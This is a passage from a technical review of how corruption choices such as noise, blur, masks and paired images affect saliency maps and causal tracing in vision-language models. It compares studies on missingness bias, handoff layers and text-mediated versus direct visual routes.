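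The logit difference also solves the problem of the missing grass, which comes from combining correct trials for both cows. With a separate map for each picture, the grass appears in the map as long as it differs from whatever covers it. Gosselin and Schyns's criticism of the linear model also applies to a VLM, which is far from linear, but comparing runs where a region is visible with runs where it is hidden does not require a linear model.

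### The main effect of a region

Divide the image into $n$ regions and let $z_i$ be 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If $f(z)$ is the model's logit difference, the main effect of region $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_i = 0].$$

Suppose each region is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. The other regions then vary in the same way in both groups of runs, so the difference between the two averages is due to region $i$ alone. As with noise, an experimenter can also calculate this difference from a covariance, because $\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, f) = p(1-p)\,\Delta_i$.

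The main effect depends on how much of the image is usually visible. Suppose the logit difference is 2 when the flank or the head is visible and 0 when both are hidden. Uncovering the flank raises the difference only if the head is hidden, so its main effect is $2(1-p)$. Now suppose the question is whether two cows have the same colour, and the logit difference is 2 when both cows are visible and 0 otherwise. Uncovering one cow raises the difference only if the other is visible, so its main effect is $2p$.

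| Chance that each region is visible | Main effect if either region is enough | Main effect if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Masks with few openings therefore favour regions that can replace each other, while nearly complete images favour regions that work only together. This may explain why people seemed to use more discs with bubbles than with noise.

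When half the regions are visible, the main effects are the same whether either of two regions is enough or the model needs both, but the interactions differ. The interaction of two regions is the average output with both visible, minus the averages with only one or only the other visible, plus the average with neither. It is −2 in the first case and +2 in the second. An experimenter can calculate the main effects and the interactions from the same runs.

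Half-visible masks have another special property. In game theory, the Banzhaf value measures a player's power as the average amount the player adds to all possible coalitions of the others. If the players are image regions and $f(S)$ is the logit difference when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the value of region $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

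where $N$ is the set of all regions. When $p = \tfrac12$, every combination of the other $n-1$ regions is equally likely, with probability $1/2^{n-1}$. The main effect is therefore exactly the Banzhaf value. However, almost all of these combinations leave about half the image visible. With 576 patches, the number of visible ones is between 264 and 312 in about 95% of masks. The Banzhaf value therefore says a lot about how the model handles half-hidden pictures and little about nearly intact ones.

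Masks, like noise, can link image regions to internal components if the experimenter repeats each run with component $c$ restored to its clean state. Suppose uncovering the cow raises the logit difference by 1.6 in the normal runs but by only 0.4 in the runs with $c$ restored. Then three quarters of the cow's effect depends on $c$ being free to change.

### From bubbles to RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, brought random masks to image classifiers. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It multiplies an image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_k$ and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the classifier confident in its answer:

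$$S_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M_i]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(I \circ M_k)\, M_{k,i}.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the chosen class. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switched each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarged the grid smoothly to 224 × 224 pixels, and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

For masks that are only on or off, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the score is the classifier's average output when a pixel is visible. That makes it a close relative of the bubbles map, with a probability in place of a right or wrong answer. Neither method subtracts the average output when the pixel is hidden, but with independent regions this does not change the ranking, because

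$$S_i = \mathbb{E}[f] + (1-p)\,\Delta_i.$$

With half-visible masks, the score is the overall average plus half the Banzhaf value. An irrelevant region therefore scores well above zero, as it does in a bubbles map, where it scores 0.75. Neighbouring pixels in RISE's smooth masks are not quite independent and tend to appear together, so RISE's maps also blur one region's effect into the next.

In one photograph of sheep, RISE showed that a network had mistaken a black sheep for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied the method to an image captioning model, mapping the regions that made it more likely to write "horse" or "carriage" next. An experimenter would do something very similar with a VLM today. RISE is still used as a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid and compares it with methods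 that use a network's internal states.

To evaluate RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the class fell. A smaller area under this curve is better. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the area was 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The test probably favours RISE, because the test replaces pixels with a constant and RISE uses similar replacements to build its maps.

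### What to put in the gaps

A region's main effect is always the effect of showing it instead of whatever fills the mask, so the choice of filling can even reverse the result. Suppose an observer with the template $(2, -1, 0, 0)$ sees a brown cow with a brightness of 110. If the mask is black (brightness 0), uncovering the cow changes the sum by 2 × 110 = 220, strongly towards "brown". If the mask is mid-grey (brightness 128), uncovering the cow changes the sum by 2 × (110 − 128) = −36, towards "black". Subtracting the map for a black cow with a brightness of 50 gives 2 × (110 − 50) = 120 with either mask. Subtracting one picture's map from the other's, which removes the grass from a bubbles map, therefore also removes the influence of the filling, at least for a linear observer.

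Preprocessing often subtracts the average colour of the training images from a picture. Setting pixels to zero after that step gives them the average colour, while doing so before it makes them black. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that masking a preprocessed image, as in RISE, amounts to using a constant fill. Reporting only that the masks "set pixels to zero" therefore leaves the fill colour unspecified.

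Any plain colour can also create new shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. Blur avoids sharp edges but preserves colour and rough shape. They found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used blur when adding pixels to an image and a constant colour when removing them. Inpainting looks more natural than either, but the generator may put the object back or add a different one.

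In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much such fillings distort a classifier's answers, an effect they call missingness bias. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so the network processed only the remaining ones.

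With half the patches black, ResNet-50 often classified images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original one. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, which suggests that it was responding to the black squares. ViT-S's predictions took much longer to change, and when they did, the new prediction was usually related to the old one.

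Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, which switches regions off in random combinations and fits a linear model to the results. They repeated it with eight filling colours. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those for another only slightly more often than random choices would. For ViT-S, agreement was guaranteed to be perfect because dropped tokens have no colour, so it isn't evidence that the maps are right. Jain and colleagues also ran a more useful test, removing the top-ranked regions to see whether the answer changed. On ResNet-50, random rankings did about as well as LIME's, which gives some reason to doubt the deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for the same type of network. On ViT-S, the rankings made for that network did best.

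The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so dropping tokens may not explain all of the reduction in bias. Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches black, and most of the bias disappeared, so the bias depends on whether a network was trained on images with such gaps. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends dropping tokens, after finding masked images that vision transformers classified correctly and ResNet-50 did not.

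These results are for classifiers, and VLMs add complications. In V-SEAM, masking changed LLaVA's image features much more than editing did, which could reflect missingness bias or the loss of more content. To remove a region, the experimenter has to drop its patches before the vision encoder, whose attention may otherwise spread the region's information to other tokens. In Qwen3-VL, which merges patches in groups of 2 × 2, that means dropping whole groups. The remaining tokens also need to keep their original position numbers, or the model will misplace the rest of the picture.

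Dropping tokens also complicates causal tracing, because dropped tokens have no hidden states in the corrupted run for the clean states to overwrite. An experimenter can still restore text tokens, but to restore visual tokens, it is simpler to keep every position and use a filling.

If training on gaps reduces the bias, masks may also be safer for testing multimodal models that were trained with them. *UMM-JEPA* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model partly by hiding random visual tokens and having it predict features of the complete image. Because this training is for image generation, it may not stop masks from distorting the model's answers to questions.

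### When a masked image gives the right answer for the wrong reason

A model or person may answer correctly from a masked image without using the information that matters in the full one. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people. Participants saw a photograph for 100 milliseconds, then chose which of two objects it had contained. For each of 40 photographs, the researchers made 50 masks with 20 Gaussian openings each, and they showed each of the 2,000 masked images 18 times. These roughly 36,000 trials gave a map of the most useful regions in each photograph. In about 10,000 further trials, people saw only the top-ranked regions, at seven cutoffs from 5% to 50%.

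Muzellec and colleagues compared these images with versions that showed the whole object and no background. They measured accuracy and consistency, which is the correlation across photographs between accuracy on the masked version and on the original.

| Visible part of the photograph | Accuracy | Consistency with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object, no background | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Regions chosen by bubbles, at one cutoff | 0.83 | 0.56 |

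Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the regions chosen by bubbles better reflect how people recognise the original photographs. Cutting out an object solves part of the task, because a bird among leaves is hard to find but easy to recognise on a plain background. People then do well even on photographs they usually get wrong. When accuracy is close to 1 on nearly every image, there is also little variation left to correlate, so some of the gap in consistency between 0.38 and 0.56 may come from this ceiling and not from a difference in strategy.

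The result supports Murray and Gold's criticism of the 2001 control experiment, which used only accuracy to evaluate the selected regions. It also suggests that when a set of regions restores a VLM's right answer, the experimenter should check whether the photographs that are easy or hard for the model are the same ones as with the full images. Comparing logit differences instead of accuracy avoids the ceiling effect.

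Muzellec and colleagues developed MAPS to reduce the number of human trials needed. It takes a map from an artificial network, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and tests whether people or other networks respond as they do to the original images. The team compared 12 ways of making these maps in 11 networks. With the best combination, people's accuracy was at least 0.84 even when only 5% of the pixels were visible. Across the cutoffs for how many pixels to keep, accuracy was higher than with bubbles. Consistency was also somewhat higher, but not significantly so (p = 0.07).

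The number of trials is less of an obstacle for a VLM. Muzellec and colleagues needed 18 repetitions because people vary from trial to trial, but a network gives the same logits each time it sees the same masked image. The 36,000 human trials therefore correspond to 2,000 model runs.

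## Whether the choice of corruption changes the components found

When Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced noise with image pairs, they got a different map of components for BLIP, but they had not matched the strength of the two corruptions. Several studies from 2026 changed only the corruption, keeping the model, questions and score the same. Some found almost no difference, while others found a clear one. The result seems to depend largely on what they restored and in which part of the model.

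### Restoring groups of tokens

SSU-Bench, the benchmark from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tests whether a VLM notices that a harmless image and a harmless request are dangerous together. For example, "Can I cross now?" is safe with a green traffic light and unsafe with a red one. The model should answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it isn't. Each of the 60 image pairs has one request and two images that differ in a single edited region.

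A generative editor made the unsafe images and also changed some pixels outside that region. The researchers therefore built pixel-local pairs. They slightly enlarged the mask around the edit, softened its edge and combined the two images:

$$I_{\text{new}} = \alpha I_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\alpha) I_{\text{safe}}.$$

The mask value $\alpha$ is 1 at the edit, falls to 0 at the mask's border and is 0 beyond it. Outside the mask, which covers a median of 2.65% of the image, the two pictures are identical. Their visual tokens still differ there, because attention in the encoder spreads the edit's effect. In early layers of the language model, restoring the tokens of the edited region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, and restoring all the other visual tokens gave 0.30 to 0.42.

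The researchers traced the 66 cases in which a model judged both images of a pair correctly. They copied states from the safe run into the unsafe run and measured how much of the safe verdict returned. Their main summary is the handoff layer, the first layer at which restoring the final token recovers more than half of the verdict on average:

$$h^* = \min\Big\{h : \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{i,h} > 0.5\Big\},$$

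where $R_{i,h}$ is the recovery for pair $i$ at layer $h$. Average recovery was at most 0.03 before this layer and at least 0.91 from it on, so the exact threshold makes little difference.

For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe images, at three standard deviations and with three samples per image. They then restored states from the run without noise and measured the return of the unsafe verdict. Noise changed the verdict to "safe" in only 62 of 198 runs, from 28 of the 66 cases. They used those 62 runs to find the handoff layers under noise.

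| Model (layers) | Pairs, safe states into unsafe run | Pairs, unsafe states into safe run | Noise, unsafe states into noisy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B (28) | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48) | 26 | 25 | 24 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for noise, because both experiments restore unsafe states. The handoff layers then differ by at most one.

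This agreement covers only the runs in which noise, like the safe image, changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". A model that answers "unsafe" whenever it can't read the image would be excluded. In the other 38 cases, noise didn't change the verdict, so there was nothing to restore, and an experimenter relying on noise would have had to drop more than half of the cases. Selecting runs by their outcome may also favour noise samples that happened to hide the hazard itself, which would make the edited region look more important.

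The handoff layer also changed little when the question or benchmark changed. When the researchers asked what the image showed ("Is the traffic light red?") instead of whether the request was safe, it was 44, 20 and 26 in the three models. On another benchmark, whose paired images are not edits of each other, it was 44, 18 and 25. The final token seems to pick up a yes-or-no answer at about the same depth whatever the question, so it is not surprising that noise didn't change that depth much.

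Restoring the edited region's tokens before the handoff layer gave an average recovery of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-VL, 0.39 in InternVL3 and 0.60 in Gemma-3 under noise, compared with 0.57, 0.34 and 0.40 with image pairs. The region therefore matters under both corruptions, but it matters most in Gemma-3 under noise and in Qwen2.5-VL with image pairs. That difference could be chance, because there were only 8 to 11 pairs per model under noise. Restoring the same number of random tokens recovered up to 0.14 under noise and at most 0.02 with image pairs. This is expected, because noise damages every token, whereas a pixel-local edit leaves little to restore outside the edited region.

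*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* also restored a large group of tokens. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of noise, a black image or a white one, and restored all the question tokens at every layer from the run on the original photograph. For questions about positions, the right answer returned in 95% to 97% of cases with all three images. For naming objects, it returned in 82% of cases with noise and 92% with black or white. The gap is 14 of 144 photographs, possibly because noise looks like a texture and so suggests an answer of its own. None of these three images contains a rival object. The result for naming objects was very different with image pairs, where the model can follow a different route.

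### Fifteen corruptions in the vision encoder

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*. They studied whether correcting a model's internal states could improve its performance on poor images, and used patching to find where a correction might work. They tested the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B on RealWorldQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. They applied 15 corruptions from four families: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital changes (such as low contrast and JPEG compression).

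For each corruption, they restored the output of one attention or MLP sub-module at a time, for all tokens together, on 100 images. They scored each sub-module by the share of the lost answer margin that restoring it recovered. The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. As a check, they restored the output of a whole encoder block, which carries all the visual information at that depth, and this reproduced the clean margin exactly.

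In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first MLP mainly repaired damage from blur and digital changes. Two attention sites, one halfway through the encoder and one at the end, helped under nearly all corruptions. An experimenter who used only blur would therefore have identified the first MLP, and one who used only noise would probably have missed it, but both would have found the two attention sites.

In InternVL3-2B, no site stood out in this way. Restoring any one of many blocks in the middle of the encoder helped a little, while restoring an early sub-module made answers worse under blur and similar corruptions. A plausible reason for the worse answers is that each sub-module adds its output to a running sum. An early MLP's clean output fits the clean sum, and adding it to a blurred sum gives a combination that occurs in neither run.

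Ovis2-4B fell between the other two models. A group of attention sub-modules in the middle and several late MLPs helped under nearly all corruptions. Restoring the MLP of its last block seemed to repair almost everything, but that MLP supplies most of the block's output. Restoring it is therefore close to restoring the whole block, which brings back the clean answer by construction. Apart from this MLP, no sub-module in any of the three models recovered more than about half of the margin.

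Piórczyński and colleagues used the same nominal severity for every corruption, but the corruptions did not affect accuracy equally. Brightness lowered it by only 1 to 4 points, so its recovery scores are noisy. A difference in strength is unlikely to explain the result for Qwen's first MLP, though, because Gaussian noise and defocus blur had fairly similar effects on Qwen's accuracy, reducing it from 65.6% to 50.8% and 53.9%, respectively.

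The corruptions also changed the encoder's states in different ways. The researchers split the squared change in the visual tokens into a part shared by all tokens and images and parts that vary with position, image and token. In an early block, the shared part made up as much as 30% of the change for the three kinds of noise and for low contrast. For JPEG compression, motion blur and elastic distortion, almost all of the change was specific to individual tokens. A patch has more effect where the corruption has changed a state more, so two corruptions can highlight different components even if the model depends on those components equally in both cases.

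### Mixing clean and corrupted states

Patching always creates a mixture of clean and corrupted states, and the mixture could itself be off-distribution. If it is, the map partly shows how well the model tolerates odd combinations. Piórczyński and colleagues tested one kind of mixture by moving each visual token gradually from its corrupted state to its clean one:

$$y(a) = (1-a)\,x_{\text{corrupted}} + a\,x_{\text{clean}}.$$

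They did this for 200 questions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian pixel noise, at the output of three encoder blocks and of the projector, the module that passes visual tokens to the language model. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to $a$ at all four sites and never fell below its value for the corrupted image. If the language model could not use the intermediate states, accuracy should have dipped or stalled on the way.

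This is reassuring for pixel noise in this model. It is weaker evidence about noise added to the tokens themselves, which starts from much stranger states, or about image pairs, where the halfway point between a brown cow and a black one might be a dark brown cow or nothing meaningful. The test also moves all the tokens together, whereas causal tracing usually restores some fully and leaves the rest corrupted.

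In a second experiment, the researchers restored randomly chosen tokens in full at the last encoder block. Restoring about a third of the tokens recovered half of the lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy began to rise with the first few tokens, so mixing clean and noisy tokens did no visible harm. When the researchers instead restored randomly chosen dimensions of every token, they needed about 60% of the dimensions to recover half of the lost accuracy, and the first 20% had almost no effect. Patching individual neurons may therefore give misleadingly low recovery, because it restores only part of each vector.

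In SSU-Bench, restoring the 4% to 6% of visual tokens that covered the region the question was about recovered 0.39 to 0.60 of the verdict under noise. This result is a reason to limit Piórczyński and colleagues' conclusion that no small part of the representation carries the damage. They chose tokens at random or by the size or variability of their activations, without regard to the question.

### Single tokens under noise and blur

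S and colleagues also patched the vision encoder, but restored only one token at one layer each time. They compared diffusion-style noise with blur and measured whether the tokens with large effects lay in the image region matching a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The table gives the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with that region, and the largest single-token effect. It omits SmolVLM, which they ran only once.

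| Model | Correlation, noise | Correlation, blur | Largest effect, noise | Largest effect, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The correlations are close to zero under both corruptions, which S and colleagues take as a sign that their main finding, that influential tokens often lie outside the target, is robust. The largest effects changed more than the correlations did. For Qwen-2.5, the standard deviation of 0.38 over ten noise runs gives a standard error of about 0.12, so the rise from 0.54 to 0.80 is about two standard errors. The change is clearer for LLaVA-NeXT. For LLaVA-1.5, it is about as reliable as for Qwen-2.5 but in the opposite direction. For DeepSeek-VL and InternVL,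 it is within the variation between runs. Blur therefore does not consistently make tokens look more important, or less important, than noise does.

The stable correlations do not show that noise and blur find the same tokens, because two maps can both be unrelated to the target region and also have no influential tokens in common. To show that they do, one would have to correlate the two maps with each other.

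The measure of overlap adds to the problem. S and colleagues used intersection over union, the area that a patch $P$ and the target box $B$ share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}.$$

A patch that lies entirely inside a box as large as $n$ patches scores $1/n$, which is 0.25 for a box of four patches and 0.01 for a box of 100. Combining images with boxes of different sizes therefore weakens the correlation. S and colleagues cite a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as an example of an influential token with little overlap, but a patch completely inside a box of 20 patches would score about the same (0.05). Recording only whether a patch is inside the box would avoid this problem.

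### Features under shuffled, blank and noisy images

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied features, which are directions in the model's hidden states that tend to correspond to one concept. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the VLM PaliGemma 2, they selected features for spatial relations, unsafe content and reading text (OCR). When they removed each of the ten strongest spatial features in turn, accuracy on questions about the matching relation fell by 12.3% on average.

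To check that the features respond to the image and not just to the question, Batra and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced the image with another from the same evaluation set, plain grey, or random pixels. They measured the change in average activation over 300 samples per feature.

| Features | Another image | Grey | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
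| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The paper's text describes the blank image as the most disruptive in every domain, but in its table, spatial features lost more activation with random pixels. The ranking of the features also changes with the corruption. Features for unsafe content depend on the image more than twice as much as spatial features when measured with the grey image, but less than spatial features when measured with random pixels.

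Grey and random pixels both remove the original image entirely, so the difference must come from what replaces it. A model may process random pixels as a texture with some spatial structure and a grey card as a harmless scene, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

The table shows changes in activation, not effects on the answer, so it doesn't show which features cause the answer. But these changes limit what patching could find. If a corruption lowers a feature's activation by 8%, patching can restore only that 8%, even if the answer depends heavily on the remaining 92%. With the image removed, all three groups kept more than 60% of their activation on average, presumably because the question alone keeps them partly active.

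### Why the findings differ

Restoring a token's state returns everything that earlier layers have put there, while restoring one attention or MLP output returns only what that module adds. If several modules supply the same information, restoring the state can recover the answer even though restoring any one module does not. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restoring all the components of a pathway together had an effect that was on average only 32% of the sum of the sizes of their individual effects. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, although some of the shortfall must come from helpful and harmful components cancelling out. Maps of single modules are therefore more likely to change with the corruption than maps of token groups, because a small change can alter which of several similar modules appears to matter. Golovanevsky and colleagues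 restored single modules, and SSU-Bench restored groups of tokens or the whole state of the final token.

The effect of the corruption also depends on which part of the model is patched. Near the pixels, blur and noise do different kinds of damage, which different encoder modules may repair. At the final token, the state mostly has to encode an answer, so it may matter little how the image lost the evidence for the other answer. This would explain why the encoder maps vary with the corruption while the handoff layers barely change. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP's text side, where every block reads the image again, so their experiment falls between these two cases.

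Corruptions of different strengths can give different results even when the components are the same. In SSU-Bench, the median gap for Qwen was 8.6 with image pairs and 2.7 with noise, so a module that restores 20% of the gap would raise the logit difference by 1.7 with pairs but only 0.5 with noise. On a map of raw effects, like the one for BLIP, the module could stand out with pairs and not show up with noise. The same noise can also affect some tasks more than others. At three standard deviations, it reduced accuracy on questions about absent objects to chance in the hallucination study but changed fewer than a third of the safety verdicts.

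Dividing by the gap removes only part of this problem. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise made a language model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases, and warns that such a baseline makes the gap too wide and so inflates recovery. The gap is the denominator, so widening it alone would lower recovery; recovery rises only if the patch also repairs the extra damage. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, 1 in the patched run and 0 in the corrupted run. Recovery is then 1/3. If noise pushes the corrupted run down to −3 and the patch still brings it up to 1, recovery is 4/6, twice as high. The researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words instead of noise, and their conclusions about the model's structure held.

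Averages can hide differences between corruptions or create them. A module that recovers 0.45 under five of 15 corruptions and nothing under the others has an average of 0.15, so it looks like one with a weak effect everywhere. An average of raw effects also gives the most weight to questions with a large gap, and noise and image pairs may produce large gaps on different questions. Averaging does not seem to distort the handoff layer, since the final token took over within one layer of the model's average in 153 of the 160 text and image pairs that the researchers traced.

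### A matched experiment

No study has varied the corruption, the size of the patch and the part of the model separately. Pixel-local pairs like those in SSU-Bench would suit such a study, because each image comes with a natural counterpart and the experimenter can also blur the original or add noise to it. For each question, the experimenter would match the corruptions by their effect on the logit difference. Blending the two images in a pair weakens the edit and changes only the edited region, although a half-blended traffic light is no longer a natural picture. If one corruption can't match the others on a question, the experimenter should drop that question for all corruptions and report how many questions this removes.

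The next step is to restore token groups and single modules in both the encoder and the language model, and to correlate the resulting maps. A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that two corruptions find different components, since even two maps made with the same corruption differ by chance. To allow for this, the experimenter can split the questions into two halves and calculate

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{noise, pairs}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{noise, noise}}\; r_{\text{pairs, pairs}}}},$$

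where each correlation compares a map from one half of the questions with a map from the other half. If the noise maps from the two halves correlate at 0.7, the pair maps at 0.8, and noise with pairs at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.6 / √0.56 ≈ 0.80. That would mean that the corruptions agree on much of the map but not all of it. Layers where recovery has to be 0 or 1 should not count, because they would make any two maps look alike.

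If the corrected correlation were close to 1 for token groups and clearly lower for single modules, patch size would explain most of the disagreement between SSU-Bench and the BLIP study. If it were close to 1 for both, unequal corruption strength would be the likelier cause. A module that only one corruption identifies could again be tested by switching it off on intact images.

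## Whether a corrupted image reveals the route a model normally uses

Even if two corruptions point to the same tokens and layers, both can mislead an experimenter about how the model works. Suppose the final token in a VLM normally reads the image tokens to name the animal in a photograph, but the question tokens also hold enough image information to name it. If noise replaces the photograph, restoring the question tokens brings back "cow". The experimenter may then conclude that the model names animals through the question tokens, even though it uses the image tokens directly when the photograph is intact.

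### Use, necessity and sufficiency

We can ask whether a model normally uses a route, whether it can answer without that route, and whether the route is enough by itself. The answers can differ. If the image tokens and the question tokens both carry the answer "cow", the model can lose either and still answer correctly. Each route is sufficient and neither is necessary, but this doesn't tell us which one the model uses when it has both.

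Attention knockout tests necessity by preventing chosen tokens from attending to others. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + M_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a relevance score and $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for any token that $i$ may attend to. Setting $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the final token gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 20% to other tokens, blocking the image raises the other two shares to 60% and 40%. A knockout therefore removes one route and strengthens the others at the same time.

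Blocking attention also leaves indirect paths open. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), preventing the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2% when the question came last. Punctuation and other tokens after the question already contained information from it, and the answer position could still attend to them.

To test whether a route is sufficient, an experimenter corrupts the image and restores only the states on that route. It is harder to test whether the model normally uses the route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, by Salazar, Frank and colleagues, proposes patching between two meaningful images and compares all three tests on the same model.

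### Opposite results from image pairs and noise

Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B questions such as "What is the person holding?" about photographs from COCO. For the test with image pairs, they chose two photographs with the same question but different answers, such as a banana and a kite. They ran the model on the banana photograph but replaced the question tokens' states at every layer with those from the kite run. The model switched to the answer for the second photograph in only 2 of 61 pairs (3.3%). The 8B and 32B versions never switched.

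In the experiment with noise images, by contrast, restoring the question tokens brought back the right answer for 81.9% of photographs. With a black or white image, the figure was 91.7%. Without any patch, the model was right only 9.6% of the time on a black image.

| Question about a photograph | Pairs: answers that follow the question tokens | Noise: accuracy after restoring the question tokens | Change in accuracy if the final token can't attend to the image | Change in accuracy if the question tokens can't attend to the image |
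|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally names objects by the direct route and uses the text-mediated route as a fallback. Noise removes the image signal, so the fallback determines the answer. For the same reason, blocking the direct route has almost no effect. An experimenter who used only noise would think that all three kinds of question depend on the text-mediated route. Murray and Gold had a similar worry about bubbles, which can lead people to use features they would otherwise ignore.

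The choice of route can affect attempts to improve a model. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* uses its results from noisy images to choose the layers and components where it strengthens visual information. This reduced hallucination, so those sites are useful, but they are not necessarily the ones the model normally depends on most.

### A conflict between two signals

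A simpler explanation needs no fallback. In the test with pairs, the image tokens carry a signal for "banana" and the question tokens carry one for "kite", so the result may only show which signal is stronger. Salazar and colleagues note this competition themselves.

Suppose the contributions of the two routes add. On the banana photograph, the image tokens contribute 6 to the logit difference between "banana" and "kite", and the question tokens contribute 2.

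| Run | From image tokens | From question tokens | Logit difference | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | 6 | 2 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Question tokens from the kite photograph | 6 | −2 | 4 | 98% |
| Noise image, question tokens restored | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Final token can't attend to the image | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

This model gives the same pattern of results as Qwen3-VL-4B, although its question tokens always contribute the same amount and nothing compensates when the image is removed. Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time and found that the question tokens had no effect on naming objects, but they measured recovery by probability. In the example, the patch raises the probability of "kite" from 0.03% to 1.8%, a recovery of only 0.02. Measured by logit difference, the recovery is 0.25, because the patch moves the score a quarter of the way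 from 8 to −8.

Some behavioural evidence makes addition plausible. Barua and colleagues predicted models' choices between an image and a conflicting passage fairly well by adding the evidence from each. *Believing Is Seeing* found that the clarity of an image and the strength of the model's prior expectation also add in log-odds, with no clear interaction in 11 of 13 fits. However, both studies combined evidence from different sources, whereas here the same image evidence travels by two routes.

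Under the additive explanation, "banana" can win against the kite's question tokens only if the image tokens contribute more than the question tokens do. The logit difference on the intact photograph must then be more than twice the difference the question tokens produce alone. If these differences were 8 and 6, the image tokens would contribute only 2, and "kite" should win in the test with pairs. With simple drawings of shapes, restoring the question tokens under noise recovered the full probability of the right answer, yet the image tokens won in all 200 pairs. The image signal would have to be very strong to explain both results. Salazar and colleagues could check whether it is using the logits from experiments they have already run.

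Neither explanation easily accounts for their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report broadly the same patching pattern as for Qwen, with naming by the direct route. But when they prevented the question tokens from attending to the image, accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. If the text-mediated route were only a fallback, accuracy should have fallen little. Perhaps the question tokens need information that both images share, such as the presence of a single shape on a white background. Patching between a circle and a square can't detect this, because the states carrying that information hardly differ between the two images. Blocking attention may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

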